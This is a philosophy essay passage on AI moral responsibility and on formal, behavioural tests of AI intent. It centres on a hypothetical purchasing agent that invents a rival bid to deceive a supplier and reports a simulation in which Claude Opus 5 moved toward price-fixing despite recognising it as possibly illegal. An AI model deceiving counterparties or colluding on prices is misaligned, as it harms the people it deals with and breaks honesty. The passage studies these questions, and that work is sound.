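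The negotiating agent can already write a competent paragraph on why deceiving suppliers is wrong. To judge whether it has moral cognition by List's method, we would ask whether crediting it with moral beliefs helps to explain its actions. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could be illegal and later moved towards similar coordination anyway, which shows how hard this is to judge. An observer who expected the recognition to restrain the model would have predicted badly. But people also do what they know to be wrong, and we tend to blame them more for it. The same record could come from an agent that understood the objection and overrode it, or from one that could state the objection without grasping why it mattered, and either agent could meet all three of List's conditions.

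## What might blame require beyond being predictable as an agent?

A three-year-old with icing on her chin tells her father that she hasn't touched the cake. She wanted the cake, wants to stay out of trouble, and is trying to deceive him. A realist about goals would accept all of this. Her father may scold her, but he doesn't blame her as he would an adult who lied to him about money. It would also be odd for Dennett's correspondent to hold a grudge against the dog that tricked him out of his chair.

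Being an intentional agent is therefore not enough for blameworthiness, even when the agent's goals are real. Having feelings as well is not enough either, since toddlers and dogs have them too. Toddlers and dogs seem to lack moral competence, the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The girl knows that her father will be cross, but she has barely begun to understand why anyone should mind being lied to. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, recommend comparing robots with animals, children and human groups because each comparison brings out different arguments about responsibility. The negotiating agent is almost the toddler's opposite, because it can explain very well why people mind being lied to, but whether it wants anything is much less certain.

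*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides philosophers into two camps on whether an AI system could ever be a moral agent. Accommodating views hold that a system could have the necessary capacities if its functional organisation were complex enough. Sceptics variously say that current systems aren't conscious, don't understand morality, lack intentionality (having states that are about something), or conform to reasons without acting on them.

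The first four of the six objections below are arguments that no present AI agent is blameworthy, which an instrumentalist about goals can accept. The last two, about causes and about interpreters, are aimed at instrumentalism itself. They are arguments that goals as instrumentalists understand them can't support blame. Even if they succeed, they leave open whether some AI agent has goals in a stronger sense.

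### Intentions borrowed from the makers

The oldest objection concerns where a machine's intentions come from.

1. A speaker is to blame for a lie only if the intention to deceive was her own.
2. An artefact's states are about things only because its makers and users gave them that meaning.
3. So an artefact has no intentions of its own, and is never to blame for a lie.

John Searle gave the classic argument for the second premise in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book for matching Chinese characters so well that his written replies look fluent. The man understands none of it, and Searle thought the same is true of a computer following a program. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the idea to language models. Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent that takes on commitments and regards its acts as its own, and that the states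 of such an agent must mean something to the agent itself. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has only malfunctioned, because only its users take the number to be about the temperature. He thinks a language model's states are like the thermometer's.

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out five conditions an action must meet for us to judge it morally. The agent has internal mental states, one of which is an "intending to act"; there is an outward event; the mental states cause the event; the event has an effect; and the effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed by it. She thinks computers plausibly meet the last four conditions but fail the first. Even if we counted some of their states as mental, they would still lack an intending to act that arises from freedom. Suppose John and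 Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and both have a gun within reach, but only John shoots. On Johnson's account, their freedom explains why John formed an intending to act and Jack didn't.

Johnson doesn't conclude that machines are morally neutral. If a child steps on a landmine years after a war, the mine explodes without anyone's help. But the people who designed it and the soldiers who laid it made it ready to explode, although none of them meant to kill that child. Johnson says the same about a program that learns for itself how best to break into computers. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but that only means they are taking a risk.

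Dennett replied to Searle that human intentionality is derived too, since natural selection designed our brains. If our beliefs are still our own, being designed can't by itself disqualify a machine from having beliefs of its own. A child still means what she says even though she gets her language and most of her early opinions from other people.

In the false bid case, it is also hard to say whom the agent could have borrowed the intention to deceive from. The mine's designer wanted explosions, but neither the firm nor the developer wanted this supplier to believe in a rival bid. The firm wanted cheap software, and the developer wanted a useful model. Johnson could answer that nobody intended to deceive the supplier, and that the firm used a risky tool. This reasonably explains why the firm is answerable, but it depends on the claim that computers have no mental states, which doesn't follow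 from the fact that people built them.

Keshet offers separate support for that claim, based on how developers train language models. He describes a system that learns to predict the next piece of human text and never samples its own output during training. That is a fair description of the first stage, but developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Unlike a thermometer, a purchasing agent trained this way has been shaped partly by how its own messages turned out. The thermometer is therefore no longer a very good comparison, though this doesn't prove that the agent's states mean anything to it.

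If the objection works, it counts against every claim that present AI agents are blameworthy, including a realist's. Even if researchers found a state in the network that represents low prices and steers the agent towards them, Keshet would say that its content was still derived. He gives much the same reply to functionalists, who identify mental states by their causal roles.

### Moral understanding without feeling

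Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, thinks that what algorithms lack is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Her argument comes to this:

1. Only a being that can act for moral reasons can be morally responsible.
2. Acting for a moral reason means caring about what it concerns, such as another person's suffering.
3. A being that has never felt anything can't care about suffering or understand what it is.
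4. AI systems feel nothing.
5. So AI systems aren't morally responsible.

A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human moral agent but has no experiences. Véliz argues that it would not really be a moral agent, and that algorithms are partial versions of it. She admits that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, but says the same is true of rocks, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms do feel. She doesn't think a moral agent must have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. But she argues that to a being that feels nothing, "values" could only be items on a list, perhaps with a number beside each.

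She considers the reply that anything that behaves like a moral agent in every respect is one. She says a programmer could only give the machine substitutes for moral reasons. An algorithm with a rule against making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and each exception the programmer added would still leave other exceptions missing. She also worries that if people start blaming algorithms, the people who built them will escape blame.

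The second worry is a reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is innocent. The vaccination example is dated, because it fits a program that works from explicit rules, whereas a language model would almost certainly recommend the vaccine. Véliz's claim that we can only reprogram an algorithm, not persuade it, is dated too. She was writing about systems that screen job applicants or find likely customers for overpriced colleges. The firm can often get its purchasing agent to stop bluffing by explaining what is wrong with bluffing. Véliz can reply that the explanation doesn't move the agent in the way it would move a person, but then the argument depends entirely on sentience.

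The best reply to Véliz is that many wrongs have little to do with pain. The supplier made a decision because of a lie. The supplier may well be a company, which can be cheated even though it feels nothing. To see why cheating it is wrong, a buyer has to understand what people rely on when they bargain, but it isn't obvious that the buyer must also have been hurt. Véliz follows Hume in holding that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally. Many Kantians think that recognising a duty can, so her second premise takes one side of an old dispute.

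Véliz also cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. They can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments, but feel no remorse or sympathy. They are good evidence for her claim, but they feel pleasure and pain like anyone else. If they aren't moral agents, it is because they don't care about other people, so their case supports the view that moral agency requires concern for others more strongly than the view that it requires sentience.

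The negotiating agent still wouldn't be blameworthy if blame didn't require sentience. *Are current AIs moral agents?* rejects Véliz's sentience requirement but still concludes that current AIs aren't moral agents, because they can't bear responsibility under any of three major accounts of it.

Nothing in Véliz's argument depends on instrumentalism. Someone can use goals as predictive tools while agreeing that the system they apply to feels nothing.

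### Someone to resent

If someone steps on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent it only in the second case. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) used this example to show how much we care about the attitudes behind what others do to us. He called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and the like *reactive attitudes*. They rest on a demand that other people show us a reasonable degree of goodwill.

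Strawson distinguished two ways we come to stop resenting someone, which Paul Russell and others call excuses and exemptions. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" are excuses. They show that the injury didn't express ill will, and we go on treating the man as someone of whom we can demand goodwill. "He's only a child" is an exemption, because it places him at least partly outside such demands. We then adopt what Strawson called the *objective attitude* and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson says you can fight such a person and even negotiate with him, but "you cannot reason with him", only pretend to.

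Negotiating with someone you can't reason with sounds a lot like the supplier's afternoon. As an objection to blaming the agent, it runs as follows:

1. Blame expresses resentment or indignation, and so makes a demand for goodwill.
2. That demand is out of place unless its target can take part in relationships where people hold each other to it.
3. Present AI agents can't take part in such relationships.
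4. So blaming them is out of place.

For Strawson, taking part includes feeling guilt or remorse when others have a claim on you. Asking for forgiveness means admitting that others could properly resent your attitude, and repudiating that attitude for the future. The agent can write the admission, but without some lasting record of the complaint, it can't repudiate anything for the future, because the next supplier will deal with a system that has no record of the episode.

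A defender of the agent can reply that this limit comes from how the firm has set the agent up. The firm could give it a permanent record of complaints and the authority to refund money. With these, the agent could acknowledge the lie, return the $8,000 and deal honestly with this supplier from then on, which many human buyers would not do. It still might not feel guilty. If guilt has to be felt, the argument about relationships depends on the same claim about sentience that Véliz makes. If guilt doesn't have to be felt, the third premise describes only current arrangements and could stop being true fairly soon.

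People already get angry with AI agents, but this is weak support for blaming them, because people also get angry with printers. Strawson treated such reactions as natural and thought that we can't give up reactive attitudes as a whole, but he also thought that they are out of place towards particular targets.

He also thought that parents can't take either attitude wholly towards young children, because the children are gradually becoming capable of the full relationship. When the father scolds his daughter about the cake, he is partly teaching her what it means to be answerable. The supplier has no such reason to scold the agent, unless the complaint will reach the people who train it.

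The toddler's goals are as real as anyone's, yet Strawson exempts her from blame. Realists about an agent's goals therefore have to answer this objection as much as instrumentalists do.

### Moral reasons and second-hand values

The first premise of another objection comes from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), in which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed one of the most influential compatibilist accounts of responsibility.

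1. Someone is responsible for an act only if it came from a process that responds to reasons, including moral reasons, and that process was her own.
2. Present AI agents don't respond to moral reasons.
3. Even if they did, their designers installed the values they act on, so the process wouldn't be their own.
4. So, on either ground, they aren't responsible.

Fischer and Ravizza set a fairly low bar for responding to reasons, so that weak-willed people can still be blamed. The process that produces an action must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and there must be at least one possible situation in which it would act on a good reason to do otherwise. Keshet argues that language models fail even a compatibilist standard. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another defend breaking one, and he thinks it can't reconcile the two. He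 concludes that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern its behaviour. But lawyers argue both sides too, and a statistical process can still respond to reasons, for much the same reason that a mechanical explanation needn't rule out a purposive one.

A more informative test would change only the moral reasons and see how the agent responds. Suppose the firm tells it in every run that nobody will check its claims. In half the runs, it also learns that any discount will come out of a junior salesman's wages. If it bluffs much less often in those runs, the risk of being caught can't explain the difference. That is some evidence that it responds to moral reasons, though it may just have learned to avoid acting like a villain in a story.

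Fluent moral judgments are even weaker evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats moral competence as the capacity to identify and weigh morally relevant considerations and produce fitting judgments. It cautions that people who rate a model's judgments highly are evaluating its output, and their ratings don't establish that the model understands morality. Blame also requires the capacity to act on such judgments, and Claude Opus 5's conduct over price-fixing in the vending simulation leaves that capacity in doubt.

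The premise about installed values is more radical, since better models wouldn't help. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that even if robots had all the capacities of a moral agent, their history would deprive them of autonomy in a way that undermines responsibility. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of two gifted academics. Ann works all hours because she has come to value philosophy above nearly everything else. Her colleague Beth has other interests, until their dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Afterwards Beth works just as hard and as wholeheartedly, but her values don't seem to be her own in the way Ann's are. On this view, a robot is like Beth because its values were also installed by others.

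But Beth already had values, and the brainwashers bypassed her ability to judge new ones. A model has no convictions when training begins, so at first there are none to override. A closer comparison is a child whose parents give her values before she can assess them. We hold her responsible when she grows up, mainly because she has had years to examine those values and drop the ones she can't accept. The negotiating agent has had very little chance to do this. It can criticise bluffing during a conversation but usually can't change its own dispositions permanently, and its developer can change them in the next release. So Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion seems right for present agents, though the agents' limited opportunity to revise their values explains it better than the fact that they were designed.

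That capacity is central to *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari, 2026). The negotiating agent may well meet List's three conditions for free will, but Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari accuse List of conflating two different things. They distinguish functional autonomy, robust free will and moral responsibility. On their account, a system has robust free will only if it can revise its ultimate ends in light of what it is committed to valuing. If the agent stops bluffing because the firm has changed its instructions, that shows functional autonomy at most. To have robust free will, it would need to be able to conclude that a low price isn't worth pursuing in this way, or at all, and change its aims accordingly. Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari hold that this presupposes consciousness and Strawson's reactive attitudes, and that even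 the most advanced language models therefore lack it. They warn of "algorithmic responsibility evasion", in which developers and institutions deflect blame by pointing to the system's agency.

The accusation against List is a little harsh, because he says himself that free will isn't sufficient for responsibility. But the distinction is useful because it lets us grant the agent a weak sort of freedom without excusing the firm. The link to consciousness needs more argument. A system that gave up one of its ultimate ends after finding that it conflicted with its other commitments would seem to have revised it, whether or not it felt anything.

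Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, defines a moral agent as one that can deliberate, reflect on its actions and their likely outcomes, assess its reasons, and act on the result. This standard doesn't appeal to consciousness, and some organisations meet it while some human beings don't. Erskine thinks current AI systems lack the necessary "reflexive autonomy", but would reassess this as the technology develops. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, also finds that today's systems fall short. She argues that future systems might learn to act out of genuine regard for others, and that this would be enough for them to bear a minimal share of responsibility alongside the people who delegated to them.

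An instrumentalist can accept everything in this objection. She could define responding to moral reasons by what an agent does in the wages experiment. The historical part does show that predicting Ann's and Beth's behaviour won't tell us which of them owns her values, because they now behave alike. But scanning their brains today might not tell us either, so realism doesn't solve that problem.

### What made the agent send the message

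A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. If attributing a goal to an agent is only a tool for prediction, the goal might likewise predict the agent's conduct without causing it.

1. An intention makes someone blameworthy for an act only if she did the act because of it.
2. An attribution can predict an act well even if nothing corresponding to it caused the act.
3. An instrumentalist claims nothing for goal attributions beyond their predictive success.
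4. So goals attributed on instrumentalist grounds can't make anyone blameworthy.

The case for the first premise goes back to Donald Davidson, who pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a nurse who stands to inherit a patient's house misreads a label and gives him the wrong drug, and he dies. A detective who knew about the will might have predicted that she would kill him, but he would be wrong to call the death murder even though his prediction came true. In the same way, the negotiating agent's situation gave it an excellent reason to invent a bid, but that reason may have nothing to do with why it sent the message.

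Internalists about agency, who hold that agents act on reasons located in their own internal states, can make this objection and still accept that a computer might one day have such states, even without being conscious. They reject the inference from "it helps to treat the system as if it had reasons" to "it acted for those reasons". Keshet rejects it too, arguing that Dennett's intentional stance explains how we anticipate a system's behaviour and establishes nothing further about the system.

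We can't observe other people's intentions either. We infer them from what people say and do, and we blame people on that basis. But this doesn't help the instrumentalist, because when we infer that the nurse meant to kill her patient, we are inferring a fact about her, which our evidence might lead us to get wrong.

An instrumentalist does better to ask for more from prediction. The detective tested his theory against a single event, but he should also have asked what the nurse would have done if there had been no will, or if the label had been easier to read. An attribution that gives the right answers to such questions tracks a difference-making cause in List's sense. For the agent, the questions are whether it would still have cited a rival if the firm had told it that price didn't matter, or if the supplier could have checked. An instrumentalist who counts these predictions will judge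 the nurse correctly, and often the agent too. But she must then say either that causing an act is nothing more than supporting such predictions, or that the predictions are evidence of a cause, in which case she is no longer an instrumentalist.

A goal might more easily explain a message if it is a pattern in the agent's conduct rather than a component of the network. A bus can tip over because its centre of gravity is too high, even though the centre of gravity isn't one of its parts. But the explanation risks being circular, because the pattern across a thousand negotiations includes the false bid it is meant to explain. To avoid this, a defender of this reading has to rely on the agent's other conduct, including what it would have done in negotiations that never took place. The goal is then a standing disposition, like greed, and people do say that a man lied because he was greedy. Philosophers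 still dispute whether dispositions are causes or only depend on them.

This objection does count against instrumentalism in particular. But it is no reason to think that present AI agents are blameless, because a realist could answer it by finding the state that produced the false bid.

### Guilty to one observer and innocent to another

The other objection to instrumentalism concerns who is doing the predicting.

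1. On the instrumentalist reading, an attribution is justified if it is a good predictive tool for whoever uses it.
2. How good a tool it is depends on the user's purposes, knowledge and equipment.
3. So "the agent intended to deceive" can be justified for one observer and not for another, although the agent and its conduct are the same.
4. Whether someone deserves blame for deceit depends on whether she intended it.
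5. Desert doesn't vary with the purposes of whoever is judging.
6. So instrumentalist attributions can't settle what anyone deserves.

The supplier will negotiate with the agent again next year, and his best policy by far is to treat it as a buyer that will say anything he can't check. An engineer at the developer may only want to know how much computing power the agent will use, and its intentions don't help her predict that. A second engineer might be able to predict every message from the network's circuits. If usefulness settled whether the agent intended to deceive, then it did as far as the supplier is concerned, but neither engineer would have any reason to say so.

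When two juries hear the same evidence about a person and reach different verdicts, we think at least one of them has made a mistake. But neither the supplier nor the engineers have made a mistake, since each uses the tool that suits the job.

An instrumentalist could remove most of the variation between observers by basing blame on the attributions that would best serve one ideal observer, who knows everything the agent did and would do and wants to predict its conduct as simply as possible. This would bring her very close to the pattern reading, on which there is a fact about whether the goal compresses the record of the agent's conduct, whatever anyone wants to use it for. The objection therefore does little to weaken the pattern reading, as long as one pattern clearly fits the record best.

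She might instead appeal to Strawson. On a common reading of his lecture, people are responsible because others hold them responsible. Responsibility would then already depend on human attitudes, so letting it depend on them a little more should be harmless. Alvarez, in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and ‘The Problem of Blame’*, warns that some of the lecture's influence rests on misreadings. Even if the common reading is correct, it offers less than the instrumentalist needs. Strawson thought that the reactive attitudes belong to the general framework of human life, which nobody can choose to leave. That framework is quite different from the purposes of a particular supplier or engineer. Within it, whether a man trod on your hand out of contempt depends on facts about him.

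Strawson also criticised philosophers who justified blame and punishment by their usefulness in regulating behaviour, which he called "not even the right sort" of basis for those practices as we understand them. An instrumentalist who bases guilt on a prediction's usefulness faces the same objection. She can avoid it by giving up desert and keeping only the kinds of responsibility that may properly vary with people's purposes. Answerability is probably one of these. What the supplier may ask the firm to explain and put right depends partly on their dealings, and the firm can owe him an explanation whether or not its agent deserves anything.

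## How can an AI agent's intent be tested from its behaviour?

Computer scientists have turned questions such as "What would the nurse have done if there had been no will?" into exact definitions of intent. Investigators don't need these definitions for some older AI programs, because engineers wrote explicit beliefs, desires and intentions into them. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) note in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* that an investigator can read such a program's intentions in its code. The negotiating agent has no line of code about rival bids, so an investigator has to infer its intent from what it does and what it would do if circumstances were different.

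### Agent or device?

It only makes sense to ask what the agent intended if it has goals at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to calculate the probability that a system does. A description of it as a *device* consists of rules that lead straight from inputs to outputs. A description of it as an *agent* names a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever best serves that goal. An observer gives the two kinds of description equal odds, watches the system, and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

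P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

G is the probability of the behaviour under the goal-based descriptions taken together, and D is its probability under the mechanical ones.

A falling stone is better described as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat could be described as either a device or an agent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

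Orseau and his co-authors tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They described the triangle either as a device, which responds only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, or as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons. Those two inputs alone allow about 10^14 sets of rules for the device. Some paths fitted the device description better, and others fitted the agent description better. A triangle that switched balloons still counted as an agent, provided it didn't switch often.

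Their formulas also show why an investigator should watch a system in varied situations. Suppose the negotiating agent can either bluff or tell the truth in each of ten negotiations, and one candidate goal, a low price, correctly predicts all ten choices. The goal-based model allows for an unknown rate of mistakes, so it gives this record a probability of 1/11 rather than 1. The mechanical model estimates separately what the system does in each kind of situation. If all ten negotiations were of the same kind, it also gives the record a probability of 1/11, and the probability that the system is an agent stays at one half. If all ten were of different kinds, the mechanical model has no earlier cases to predict from and gives each choice a probability of one half. The probability of the whole record is then (1/2)^10, or 1/1024, and the probability that the system is an agent rises to about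 99 per cent.

This is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern. The varied record takes about 3.5 bits to describe with the goal and 10 without it. But the answer depends on how we measure simplicity. If a device can be any computer program, it can be one that takes a goal as input and works out the best actions. That program lets us redescribe any agent as a device using a fixed number of extra bits, so the agent description can never be much shorter than the device description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. Since this penalty doesn't count the planning in their agent descriptions, almost everything might then look like an agent, so they also propose a penalty for agent descriptions. A fixed standard of this sort would give the supplier and the engineers the same verdict, but someone still has to choose the standard.

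Even with a good standard, this test shows only that the system is probably pursuing a low price, not whether it meant to deceive anyone.

### Would the act still have had a point?

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one man. Most people think he may divert it. They are less willing to allow this if the side track loops back to the main one, so that the trolley will reach the five unless it hits the man. If the man had been able to jump clear, the bystander would still have pulled the lever in the first case, but doing so would have been pointless in the second.

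*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in a way that captures this difference. Roughly, a person who takes an action intends an outcome if he would not have taken the action had it made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. To work out what he would have done, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that he has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each way things could turn out, and that he picks the action with the highest expected utility given his beliefs about what causes what.

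They define a degree of blameworthiness separately. It compares the act with each alternative:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N.

δ is how much likelier the act made the outcome than the alternative would have, or zero if it made it no likelier. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the person acting, and N sets how little weight we give to costs. The final figure comes from whichever alternative gives the highest result. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost is so high that Bob's blameworthiness can be close to zero. If the false bid had a 90 per cent chance of misleading the supplier, and an honest request would have misled nobody and taken no more effort, the agent's figure is 0.9.

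The girl with icing on her chin could get the same 0.9, because the formula doesn't account for moral competence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner present the measure as one ingredient of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention. It measures how much avoidable difference someone made, which is useful to know before blaming anyone but doesn't show that blame is appropriate.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that is easier to test. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If the car were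 certain to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so on this definition he didn't intend to destroy it.

Suppose the negotiating agent cares only about how much money it saves. It estimates a 0.9 chance that the false bid will convince the supplier, who would then take $8,000 off. Bluffing would therefore save $7,200 on average, compared with $1,000 for an honest request.

First we guarantee the discount by supposing that an honest request would bring exactly the same price cuts as the bluff. The honest request is then also worth $7,200, so the agent no longer has a reason to bluff. This means the agent intended to get the discount by bluffing.

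Next we guarantee the false belief but not the price. Suppose a rumour convinces the supplier that there is a rival bid in exactly the cases where the bluff would have convinced him. If his price depends only on his beliefs about the competition, an honest request again saves $7,200. So the agent also intended the supplier to believe something false, as a means to the discount.

Suppose also that any discount comes out of a junior salesman's wages. If we guarantee that he loses the money even when the agent asks honestly, the honest request still saves only $1,000 on average, and the bluff is still the better option. So the agent didn't intend the salesman's loss, even if it knew about it.

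In general, Ward and colleagues require that

expected utility of what the agent did ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcome fixed as it would have been.

Sometimes we have to guarantee several outcomes together. Someone may give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, even though no single benefit would have been enough. Ward and colleagues therefore allow sets of outcomes but require the smallest set that works. Otherwise we could add the salesman's loss to the discount and call both intended.

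The new definition also corrects a fault in the earlier paper's account of which outcome an agent intends. Suppose an app picks videos to keep a user watching. Its best possible result is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, though nothing the app does can cause this. The earlier definition implies that the app intends the user to watch only when he is asleep. Under the new definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision caused, according to its model of the world.

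### Inferring intent without knowing the goal

These calculations start from a utility function, but an investigator usually doesn't know what an agent values. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition. The investigator fixes an outcome in the agent's situation. If the agent then changes what it does, it intended the outcome, again subject to the rule about the smallest set. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always chooses optimally, however its situation changes, and drops its original plan whenever another is just as good.

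They first apply the behavioural definition to other researchers' published experiments. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs to the right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far end of the level. An agent trained on this version by trial and error learned to play well, but when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still carried on to the end of the level. The agent's behaviour didn't change even though it was guaranteed to get the coin, so the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it.

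Anyone who watched the first agent only on standard levels could have predicted its route perfectly by assuming it wanted the coin. An instrumentalist who counts only past successes would have to call this attribution justified, but one who also counts how well it predicts behaviour on altered levels can reject it.

Ward and colleagues then gave GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023, pairs of prompts that differed in whether some outcome had already happened. In one pair, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself, but when he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him medical help.

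In another demonstration, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If he had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that this was a good choice, but if he had mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to get him to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana" once he had, which suggests that it intended the means as well as the end.

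The apple serves as a control, showing that GPT-4 was responding to the banana and not to the mere mention of fruit. The test is harder to interpret when the added sentence does more than fix the outcome, as in another example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user said he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the subject until the added sentence named it. Or it may have understood all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may really have intended to teach him.

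A test of the negotiating agent would have the same problem. We could tell it that the supplier already believes another vendor has offered $40,000. If it then stops inventing bids, it may have been inventing them only to create that false belief, or our message may have reminded it that lying about bids is wrong. In a control run, the supplier would ask whether anyone else has made an offer, without believing that anyone has. If the agent keeps bluffing there, the reminder is a less likely explanation. If it bluffs even when the supplier is already convinced, it may still have intended to deceive, because it loses nothing by repeating a lie and real agents don't always drop a plan when another is just as good.

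These demonstrations are fairly good evidence that the method can work, but they rest on individual exchanges with GPT-4, which is several generations old. Small differences in wording can also change a language model's answer, so a serious investigation would need many runs of each version.

### Side effects and future bluffs

Suppose the agent makes up a bid only to fill the box on the order form. If the supplier were guaranteed to form the false belief anyway, the agent would still make up the bid, because the box would still be empty. So on Ward's definition the agent didn't intend the deception, even if it was certain to happen. The Model Penal Code would still treat the agent as having deceived the supplier knowingly.

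*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definitions on the law instead and covers such cases. An agent *directly* intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. It also directly intends any result that is a necessary step towards something it directly intends. It *obliquely* intends a result if it intends something else and regards the result as an almost certain consequence of its action or of getting what it intends.

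The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. Even if he thinks the bomb has only a small chance of going off, he knows the passengers will almost certainly die if it does, so he obliquely intends their deaths. This is true even if the bomb fails or the police sold him a fake, because his intent depends on his own estimate when he planted it. By the same reasoning, the order-form agent obliquely intends to deceive the supplier, even if the supplier sees through the lie.

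Ashton also defines *ulterior intent*, which an agent has if it foresees a situation in which it would act with direct or oblique intent and is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. A purchasing agent with a fixed policy of bluffing whenever a supplier can't check could therefore intend to deceive before it has written to anyone. Ashton recognises that punishing this would mean punishing crimes before they happen. Still, it makes sense for a developer to look for it when deciding whether to release the agent.

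Read literally, Ashton's definition of direct intent covers far too much. Where an aim is hard to establish, the definition accepts an *implicit aim*, which exists if the agent could have done something that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. This is meant for cases like a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head and says he wasn't trying to hurt him. But it would also mean that the order-form agent directly intended to deceive the supplier after all, because leaving the box empty would have been less likely to deceive them. Every self-driving car on the road would directly intend the collisions it might have, because it could have stayed in the garage. Ashton mentions the garage problem as a difficulty for controlling such a car, but it is also a good reason not to infer direct intent this way.

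### How close does an agent come to causing the harm?

Instead of asking for an agent's reasons, Cano Córdoba and colleagues measure how much its behaviour promotes an outcome. They describe the world as a set of states and calculate three probabilities of reaching the outcome from a given state. P_max is the probability under the policy most likely to reach it, P_min is the probability under the policy least likely to, and P_agent is the probability under the agent's actual policy. From these they define two measures:

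scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention-quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the outcome is that the supplier believes in a rival bid. The most honest way of negotiating leaves a 0.1 chance of this, because suppliers sometimes jump to conclusions. The most deceptive way gives 0.9, and the agent's way gives 0.8. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, so the agent had a lot of influence over what the supplier believed. The intention-quotient is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 0.875, so the agent came close to deceiving the supplier as effectively as it could. If the possible probabilities had run only from 0.85 to 0.9, even a quotient of 1 would be weak evidence of intent.

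For a sequence of decisions, they average the quotients, weighting each by scope of agency, so moments when the agent could do a lot count for more. In their main case study, a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. They treated an average scope of agency of at least 0.5 as enough to draw a conclusion. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counted as evidence of intent, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. They left cars that stop for no reason out of the comparison.

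On the actual sequence of events, the car's quotient was 0.73 but its scope of agency was only 0.18. It had behaved almost as badly as it could, but by then it could hardly have changed the outcome. The researchers therefore generated similar scenarios, varying the ice, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. They did the same for two other driving programs:

| Driving program | Scenarios examined | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
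|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

The behaviour of these programs in the original accident was not enough to distinguish them with any confidence, but their behaviour in the altered scenarios was. Adding scenarios doesn't always help, however, since the second program's quotient seemed to settle near the middle.

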